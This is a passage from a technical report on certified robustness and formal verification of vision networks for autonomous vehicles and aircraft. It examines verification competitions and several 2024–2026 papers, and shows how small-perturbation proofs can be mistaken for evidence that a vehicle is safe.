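Tobler and colleagues then wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language that checks a proof that the code meets its specification. The replacement calculates with exact fractions. Like Massena and colleagues' method, it compares the winning score's lead with a Lipschitz limit, but it computes a separate limit for each pair of scores.

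The old and new programs gave almost the same results on networks trained with Leino and colleagues' own method, which rewards robustness. For CIFAR-10 photographs, the old program's certified accuracy was only 0.22 percentage points higher. The bugs therefore matter less for routine comparisons than for networks that have unusual weights or come from a source an engineer has reason to distrust.

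The replacement's specification still treats the network as if it used exact arithmetic, so the problem with rounding in the car remains. It handles only simple networks, without the convolutional layers common in image recognition, and took 19 hours to prepare the limits for the CIFAR-10 network. None of the studies described here reports a comparable proof of the code for the smoothing methods that have certified full-size street scenes.

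### Stable answers and correct ones

The same experiments show how often a certified answer is wrong. The last two columns below follow from the published accuracies.

| Images | L2 radius | Certified | Right, if certified | Right, if not certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 95.74% | 99.6% | 70% |
| Clothing | 0.25 | 83.65% | 95.1% | 58% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.141 | 46.12% | 77.9% | 40% |

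A certified answer is more likely to be right, since the network tends to make its mistakes on images near a class boundary. But 22% of the certified answers on the photographs were wrong. A safety case that cited the 46.12% of photographs with certified answers would count those mistakes as successes, whereas the certified accuracy, 35.95%, excludes them.

ISO/IEC notes that a stability criterion needs prior information about the expected output. Labels provide this on a test set, but on the road engineers need another source, such as a map of known signs or a clearer view of the same sign a second later. These sources can also be wrong, so the safety case needs evidence about their errors.

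ISO/IEC also has a *relevance criterion*, which concerns the parts of the input that determine the answer. Its example is checking that a network recognises a vehicle by pixels on the vehicle, such as the wheels. A certificate doesn't show which pixels determined the answer, so a network that recognises stop signs by the pole behind them could still be certified on every test image.

### From frames to the car's behaviour

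A car can stay safe despite some wrong answers from its network, and can crash even when most of the answers are right. To relate the network's correctness to the car's safety, engineers need a model of how the car and its surroundings respond to the network's output. ISO/IEC calls the resulting property *reachability*, meaning whether the system can reach a dangerous state from given starting states.

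*Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) combines a smoothing certificate with a steering controller. A network classifies the weather from a camera frame, and the system converts the result into a range for the tyres' *cornering stiffness*, the sideways force they produce per radian of slip. The controller then selects a speed and steering settings that keep the car stable throughout that range.

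| Weather | Cornering stiffness, in thousands of newtons per radian | Predictions that count as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 80–120 | Any |
| Light rain | 60–80 | Light rain, heavy rain, snow |
| Heavy rain | 40–60 | Heavy rain, snow |
| Snow | 20–40 | Snow |

Mistaking rain for snow only makes the car drive more slowly, so the certificate doesn't have to rule it out. The radius comes from the same formula as for voting over camera positions, (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), but σ is now the noise added to each pixel value, and p_B is the largest share of any unsafe class. Suppose that in heavy rain the vote is 60% heavy rain, 30% snow and 10% light rain, with σ = 0.5. Certifying that the answer won't change at all means comparing heavy rain with snow, which gives a radius of 0.19. If we only need the answer to stay safe, we can compare heavy rain with light rain, the unsafe answer, and the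 radius doubles to 0.38. A certificate is easier to get when we know which errors the controller can tolerate.

In tests, an attack altered the images to make the car drive too fast. The table shows the study's instability score, which was zero without an attack. The last column gives the best result among three noise levels.

| Images | Attack, ordinary network | Attack, smoothed network |
|---|---|---|
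| CARLA simulator, weather | 200.0 | 6.4 |
| RTK, road surfaces | 37.5 | 19.0 |
| RobotCar, weather | 61.5 | 6.8 |

The certified L2 radii were about 0.6 with σ = 0.25, 1.1 with σ = 0.5 and 2 with σ = 1.0. (One table in the study pairs a radius of 2.26 with σ = 0.25, but sampling couldn't certify a radius that large, so the table's entries are probably in the wrong order.) Yang and colleagues give the attack strength as 255, without a unit. If this is an L2 norm in grey levels, it equals 1.0 on the 0-to-1 scale. If it is an L-infinity norm, it allows any image. Either way, the attack exceeded the radius of 0.6 for the best CARLA result, so the fall from 200 to 6.4 is a test result that the certificate doesn't guarantee.

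A second version predicted the stiffness as a number. Median smoothing reduced its instability under attack from 200 to zero on all three datasets. It drove at only a little over half the speed of the version that named the weather, with or without smoothing.

The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that the range given to the controller contains the true stiffness. If the network predicts snow in heavy rain, the controller receives a range of 20 to 40, while the true value is between 40 and 60. This prediction counts as safe, but the stability theorem no longer applies. The controller could instead allow for every stiffness from the bottom of the predicted range up to 120, which would restore the guarantee, probably at a lower speed.

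Even with this repair, the theorem covers only steering on a road with uncertain grip, not pedestrians, other vehicles or signs. It also assumes that the answer on the unaltered image is right. Ghalan and colleagues similarly derived the allowed error for steering networks from the space available in the lane, but they averaged over the whole road, which could hide errors on a single bend.

For networks that label each pixel, the effect on the car depends on where the errors fall. The best smoothing result at a radius of 0.82 certified the right label for 82% of the pixels in a street scene. The other 18%, about 377,000 pixels, hardly matter if they are scattered across the sky, but they are enough to cover about 590 pedestrians, each 40 pixels tall and 16 wide.

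*Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Cheng, Knoll and Liao, 2021) proposes a measure that ignores errors outside the critical part of the image, and errors along an object's border if the planning software keeps enough distance from the object. It then slides a square window over the rest of the image and reports a danger if too large a share of the pixels inside the window are wrong. In the paper's example camera, one pixel covers about 0.9 centimetres at a distance of 50 metres, so a single wrong pixel is harmless, but a dense cluster may mean the system has missed a child.

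Checking one window size isn't enough. If the limit is 40% wrong pixels per window, an image with at most one wrong pixel in every 2 by 2 window (25%) passes at that size, but it can still have four wrong pixels in a 3 by 3 window (44%) and fail there. Cheng and colleagues apply the measure to ordinary predictions, but one could also count every uncertified pixel as wrong, which would turn a per-pixel certificate into a statement about objects of a given size.

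A complete driving system has many such parts. Burgio and colleagues suggest that each supplier state what a component needs from the others and what it provides. For example, a sign classifier might guarantee a stable label if its crop changes by at most one grey level, and the detector would then have to guarantee that the crop changes no more than that. Burgio and colleagues call it an open challenge to derive the accuracy of the whole system from uncertain parts.

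### A stop sign certified at one grey level

Suppose a sign classifier correctly identifies all 100 of its labelled test images of stop signs, and a verifier has certified it on every image at an L-infinity radius of one grey level. This assumption is generous, since the contest's sign networks have no certificates at that radius. The images show clear weather. The verifier checked the 32-bit network, but the car runs an 8-bit version.

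The manufacturer wants to support two claims. One is that fog won't make the car miss a stop sign. The other is that switching to a new image decoder, whose output differs from the old one's by at most one grey level in any value, won't make the car miss a stop sign it would have recognised before.

| What the engineers must show | Fog | New decoder |
|---|---|---|
| The set contains the disturbance | No evidence: fog changes values by dozens of grey levels | Some evidence: the decoder's limit equals the radius, but cropping or resizing might enlarge the change |
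| The results extend to the road | No evidence: no test image shows fog | Some evidence: at least 97% of similar images, if the 100 are a random sample |
| The proof holds in the car | No evidence: the car runs a different network | No evidence, for the same reason |
| The stable answers are correct | Evidence only for clear images | Carried over from the old decoder |
| Correct answers lead to safe driving | No evidence | Carried over from the old decoder |

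The decoder claim is easier to support because it concerns a change to a car that already has a safety case. If every label stays the same, the car behaves as before, and the earlier evidence about correctness and driving still applies. Engineers could fill most of the remaining gaps by certifying the 8-bit network on about 3,000 random images and checking that the detector's crops don't move. They would then be 95% confident that at least 99.9% of such images have a certificate. They would still have to argue that the rest are acceptable, because those might be frames of one badly lit sign that the car fails to recognise throughout its approach.

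More work on this certificate wouldn't fill the first row for fog, because no useful network could be certified at a radius large enough to cover the changes fog makes to an image. The engineers need a perturbation set built from fog densities and distances and checked against real fog. They then have to gather the evidence for the other four rows again using that set.

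## How are results on tiny perturbations presented as safety evidence?

Verification papers often open with self-driving cars or aircraft, then report proofs about tiny changes to small images. Most of their conclusions are modest, but a reader can combine the opening with a percentage from the results and mistake them for evidence about a vehicle.

Six documents from 2024 to 2026 show how much the application described in a document's opening can differ from what its experiments test. Each mentions road vehicles or aircraft in its abstract or introduction, and each reports the results of running a verifier on networks that take images as input. The six are not a random sample, so they can't show how common any practice is.

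Three of the six papers concern a particular task. *Verification for Object Detection* (2024), by Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, checks whether a detector keeps its box on a runway. (This is not the Cohen of randomized smoothing.) *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025), by Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, analyses segmentation networks, and Ghalan and colleagues studied steering in the CARLA simulator. Two others try to reduce the time or memory that verification needs. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), by Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, verifies similar images together, and *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), by Vorobyov and Ilyushin, divides the work between graphics cards to save memory. The sixth is the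 2026 competition report by Ladner and colleagues.

| Document | Words from the abstract or introduction | What the verifier checked | What the researchers conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladner and colleagues | Guarantees "are essential for certification and reliability" | Many kinds of network; traffic signs of 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 pixels, at 1 to 15 grey levels | Which kinds of verifier did best |
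| Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues | "more secure and robust machine learning applications" | Two small detectors; digits at 90 × 90 pixels and runways at 256 × 256, with noise of up to 0.5 grey levels | Their method gives tighter limits; the required stability is an open question |
| Hashemi and colleagues | "delivers reliable safety guarantees" | Segmentation of images up to 2048 × 1024 pixels, under randomly drawn perturbations | The method "does not provide deterministic guarantees" |
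| Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen | "Guaranteeing the safety of these networks is imperative" | Digits at 28 × 28 pixels, at 0.003 to 26 grey levels; CIFAR-10 photographs at 32 × 32, at 0.26 | Verification is 2.3 times as fast on average |
| Vorobyov and Ilyushin | "safety-critical contexts where errors are intolerable" | Digit and CIFAR-100 networks from the competition, and large artificial networks | Verification needs less memory per card |
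| Ghalan and colleagues | "a viable complement to simulation" | Four small steering networks, with one number for the strength of fog, darkness or low sun | Verification is viable for "a narrow aspect of automated driving verification" |

None of these researchers claim that a particular car or aircraft is safe. In three of the six documents, the conclusion is about tools, speed or memory, and the safety-critical use is only background.

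### A road in the introduction, a thumbnail in the test

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen mention autonomous cars, medical diagnosis and surveillance. Their largest test images have 3,072 values, about 0.05% of the number in a 1920 by 1080 frame. The small size isn't a problem for their experiment, because they compare their method with MIPVerify, the verifier they built it on, using the same networks, images and radii. Both programs settle every case, so the comparison is about running time.

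Vorobyov and Ilyushin also measure memory use, which has little to do with driving. When two graphics cards shared the work on one artificial network, the peak memory on each fell from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. Other researchers can repeat such measurements on standard test networks, but the results don't establish whether memory use would fall as much for a network that processes camera frames.

Some of the safety language is also conventional. Kaulen and colleagues opened the 2025 competition report with a paragraph about autonomous driving and the need for guarantees, and the 2026 report opens with an identical paragraph.

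### "Verified" without the radius or the total

In the 2026 competition's main track, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, has 3,164 of 3,373 checks (94%) listed as "verified". It proved the property in 1,982 of these, or 59% of all checks, and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. Counting both makes sense for a contest, since each settles the question and earns ten points, but they are opposite results for someone who wants to use the network, because a counterexample shows that the property does not hold.

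The competition's object-detection task has a high success rate but no stated radius at all.

A percentage can also mislead if its total is left out. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen certified 49 of 50 CIFAR-10 photographs at a radius of 0.26 grey levels. Those 50 were the ones the network classified correctly out of the first 100 in the test set. The certified accuracy is therefore 49%, but a summary that counted only those 50 would report 98%. The paper gives the numbers needed to work this out.

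### Radii that suit the solver

Many benchmarks set the radius to make the problems suitably difficult for verifiers. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) explains in its description of the OVAL21 benchmark that, with one radius for all images, some properties are easy for every tool and others are too hard for any of them.

OVAL21 gives each image its own radius. Two quick searches produce a lower and an upper value, and the benchmark uses the point two thirds of the way from the lower to the upper. If the values are 1 and 4 grey levels, the radius is 3.

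Other experiments use the verifier itself to find the radius:

- *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes a similar search for each image. If a baseline verifier finds a counterexample, the search tries a smaller radius. All 690 of the resulting problems require the verifier to split into cases.
- *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes an approach from both sides. The search raises the largest radius that the solver could prove and lowers the smallest one that it could disprove, in steps of 0.002, until the solver reaches its one-hour limit.

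These are good ways to compare verifiers, because most of the differences between tools show up on hard problems. But we can learn little about the networks from the resulting success rates, because a more robust image gets a larger radius and the share proved can stay the same.

A small radius also makes it practical to test more images. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen verified 980 handwritten digits at a radius of 0.00001, or about 1/400 of a grey level. This took 9 seconds per image, compared with nearly five minutes for the same network at a radius of 7.7 grey levels. The smaller radius is adequate for studying how the method scales to large sets of images, but a certificate at that radius has no practical value for a network that reads 8-bit images.

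Even the larger radii in these experiments are small compared with the differences between real images. The two most similar digits in the test set differ by 84 grey levels in at least one pixel, eleven times the radius of 7.7. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) reports the same pattern for the 2021 competition, whose largest radius was about 13 grey levels. A certificate for one test image therefore doesn't cover any other image in the set.

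### Removing the easy and the hopeless cases

The competition's vision-transformer task uses CIFAR-10 photographs and a radius of one grey level. (A transformer is a type of network that relates each part of the image to every other part.) Before choosing 100 photographs for each of the two networks, the designers removed two groups:

1. photographs for which an attack program found a counterexample, using up to 1,000 random starting points
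2. photographs that a simple form of bound propagation could already certify.

The remaining photographs are neither trivial to verify nor easy to attack, so they help distinguish good verifiers from better ones. But the share of them that a tool certifies can differ from the network's certified accuracy, which is the share of all photographs that are both classified correctly and certified. Suppose a network classifies 600 of 1,000 photographs correctly. An attack breaks 250 of those, and a simple verifier certifies another 250. If a better verifier then certifies 60 of the remaining 100, its benchmark score is 60%, while the network's certified accuracy is 31% (310 of 1,000).

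Filtering can also make a network look worse. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark of 60 checks taken from a pool of 60,000. α,β-CROWN had left 5% of the pool undecided after 1,000 seconds, but the designer deliberately drew 18 of the 60 checks from that group, so undecided cases make up 30% of the benchmark.

Such filters exist because simple methods already solve a large part of the competition. SuperSimple, the deliberately basic tool, settled 1,551 of the 3,373 checks in the main track. Its developer suggests that a benchmark SuperSimple can almost completely solve is little use for measuring further progress.

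Removing images that an attack can break can let a faulty verifier go unnoticed. If all the remaining properties are true, a verifier that wrongly certifies everything it is given still gets a perfect score. The transformer task's designers warn about this. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) offers a partial remedy, a set of test problems whose robustness is proven mathematically, without relying on any verifier's answer. Another benchmark in the competition contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find.

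### Three images per network

A competition benchmark may use at most six hours of solver time. The traffic-sign task allows 480 seconds per check, so 45 checks fit. That allows three images per network, with three networks and five radii. A single radius would have allowed 15 images per network.

Three images are enough to show whether a verifier can handle this kind of network, but they provide very little evidence about the network's robustness. Even if the images were a random sample and the verifier certified all three, the true share of certifiable images could be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence.

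### When a guarantee is a statement about random draws

Hashemi and colleagues define a robust pixel as one that keeps its label under every allowed perturbation. Their guarantee is weaker than that. For street scenes of 960 by 720 pixels, it works as follows:

1. The method draws 8,000 random perturbations of one image and sets limits on the network's outputs so that all but one of these draws fall inside.
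2. If more than 0.1% of all such perturbations broke the limits, the chance of seeing only one or none in 8,000 would be about 0.3%.
3. The method can therefore be 99.7% confident that at least 99.9% of perturbations drawn in the same way stay within the limits.
4. It counts a pixel as robust if its original label is the only one possible within those limits.

These results are useful evidence about random disturbances, such as camera noise, but much weaker evidence about robustness to an attacker, even though the paper calls the perturbations adversarial. In an image with 2,073,600 values, only about 1/1,440 of a random perturbation's length typically points towards a given flat class boundary.

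The researchers disclose these limits by listing the coverage and confidence for each network and stating in the conclusion that the guarantees aren't deterministic. But the abstract refers to "reliable safety guarantees" without any such qualification.

The competition also lists answers based on sampling in the same column as proofs. A tool called SobolBox samples the perturbation set, searches for the most extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if none of them violates it. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound", but the competition gives them full points unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. The results table includes 204 such answers from SobolBox.

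### A runway detector and half a grey level

The runway study includes both a useful advance and several of these habits. It measures a detector's accuracy by the intersection over union (shared area divided by combined area) of the predicted and true boxes. A verifier computes a range for each edge of the predicted box, and the new method then finds the lowest intersection over union within those ranges.

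Suppose the true box measures 100 by 100 pixels and each edge of the predicted box may be up to 10 pixels off. Moving an edge further from its true position never increases the overlap, so the overlap is lowest when every edge is off by the full 10 pixels. Of the 16 such combinations, the smallest box, 80 by 80, has the lowest overlap, 0.64.

Ordinary interval arithmetic gives a much lower figure because it combines the smallest shared area, 6,400, with the largest predicted box area, 14,400, although no single box has both. This gives an overlap of 6,400 / (10,000 + 14,400 − 6,400) ≈ 0.36. If the overlap must be at least 0.5, only the new method can certify this box.

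The difference was just as clear on the runway images. For the same network at the smallest noise level in the table below, interval arithmetic certified 25.0% of boxes and the new method certified 97.2%. The table gives the new method's results, assuming that the images use a 0-to-1 scale.

| Change | Size in grey levels | Boxes certified |
|---|---|---|
| Each value changes separately | 0.10 | 97.2% |
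| | 0.15 | 75.0% |
| | 0.20 | 27.8% |
| All values change equally | 1.0 | 94.4% |
| | 1.5 | 86.1% |
| | 2.0 | 66.7% |

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues call these changes "white noise" and "brightness", and describe them as plausible. These names suggest conditions that a camera would meet, but the changes are too small to represent them. A daytime camera typically has noise of about 2 grey levels, and a pilot would not notice the scene getting brighter by 2 levels. The camera movements in the competition's MetaRoom task are also too small, at a hundredth of a millimetre.

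The number of images is also unclear. The paper gives it as 40, but no whole number out of 40 comes to 97.2%. All the percentages in the table fit a total of 36. The researchers may have left out four images on which the detector was already wrong, which would be reasonable, but they don't explain the difference.

They also looked at a series of images from one landing approach. With a brightness change of up to half a grey level, the lowest guaranteed overlap was 0.34, for an image taken far from the runway. They describe this as instability in the detector. The verifier's ranges can be wider than the true ones, so the low figure may only mean that the verifier couldn't prove a higher one.

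In a full landing system, a second network finds the runway's corners in a crop around the detector's box. Another team had verified such a network, and 10⁻⁸ was the only noise level at which every test passed. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues take the smaller of the two networks' radii, 10⁻⁸, as the limit for the whole system, and call this combination naive.

A change of 10⁻⁸ is about 1/400,000 of a grey level. Above an eighth of full brightness, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are farther apart than that. Taking the smaller radius is also not enough for a proof, because the noise could shift the crop that the second network receives.

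In the conclusion, the researchers leave open at what distance from the runway an aircraft's detector should be stable and how much overlap it needs. Without those answers, nobody can tell whether 97.2% is good enough.

### Limits stated in the right place

Ghalan and colleagues explain that "certified" means only that a calculated limit stayed below a threshold, not that a vehicle is approved for road use. They also mark their four clear-weather certificates as vacuous, because the deviation in clear weather is zero by definition. Counting those four would have raised the number of certificates from five to nine.

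The paper also reports that 16 more networks, trained for the arterial road using two network sizes and eight random starting points, all failed a stricter driving test than the one in its main results. A clean lap by one trained network may therefore not be typical of the method that produced it.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin caught an error in their own comparison. In early runs, their method appeared to have a 27-fold advantage, but the two programs were doing different amounts of work. They added a setting that gives both the same workload and explained the false result in the paper.

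### What to report beside a radius

A reader needs a few facts to interpret any certified radius. The table lists them for the runway detector and for the largest radius certified with smoothing on full-size street scenes.

| Fact | Runway detector | Street scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Norm and unit | L-infinity, 0.10 grey levels | L2, 0.82 on a 0-to-1 scale |
| Resolution at which it applies | 256 × 256, after resizing | 2048 × 1024, before resizing |
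| Where the radius comes from | Chosen for the experiment, without a sensor measurement | The added noise and the voting threshold |
| Property | The box overlaps the true one by at least 0.5 | The pixel keeps its label |
| Share certified | 97.2%, apparently 35 of 36 images | 82% of pixels with the right label, in 100 frames |
| Type of guarantee | Deterministic, apart from rounding | At most a 0.1% chance of any false certificate in a frame; applies only to the vote |
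| Disturbances excluded | Typical camera noise, patches, fog, camera movement | Patches, fog, camera movement; camera noise needs a separate argument |

These facts fit into two sentences, so page limits are a poor reason to leave them out. For the runway detector, the sentences could read: "On 35 of 36 simulated runway images, resized to 256 by 256 pixels, we proved that the predicted box overlaps the true one by at least 0.5 if no pixel value changes by more than 0.1 grey levels. We chose this limit for the experiment, and it is smaller than ordinary camera noise."
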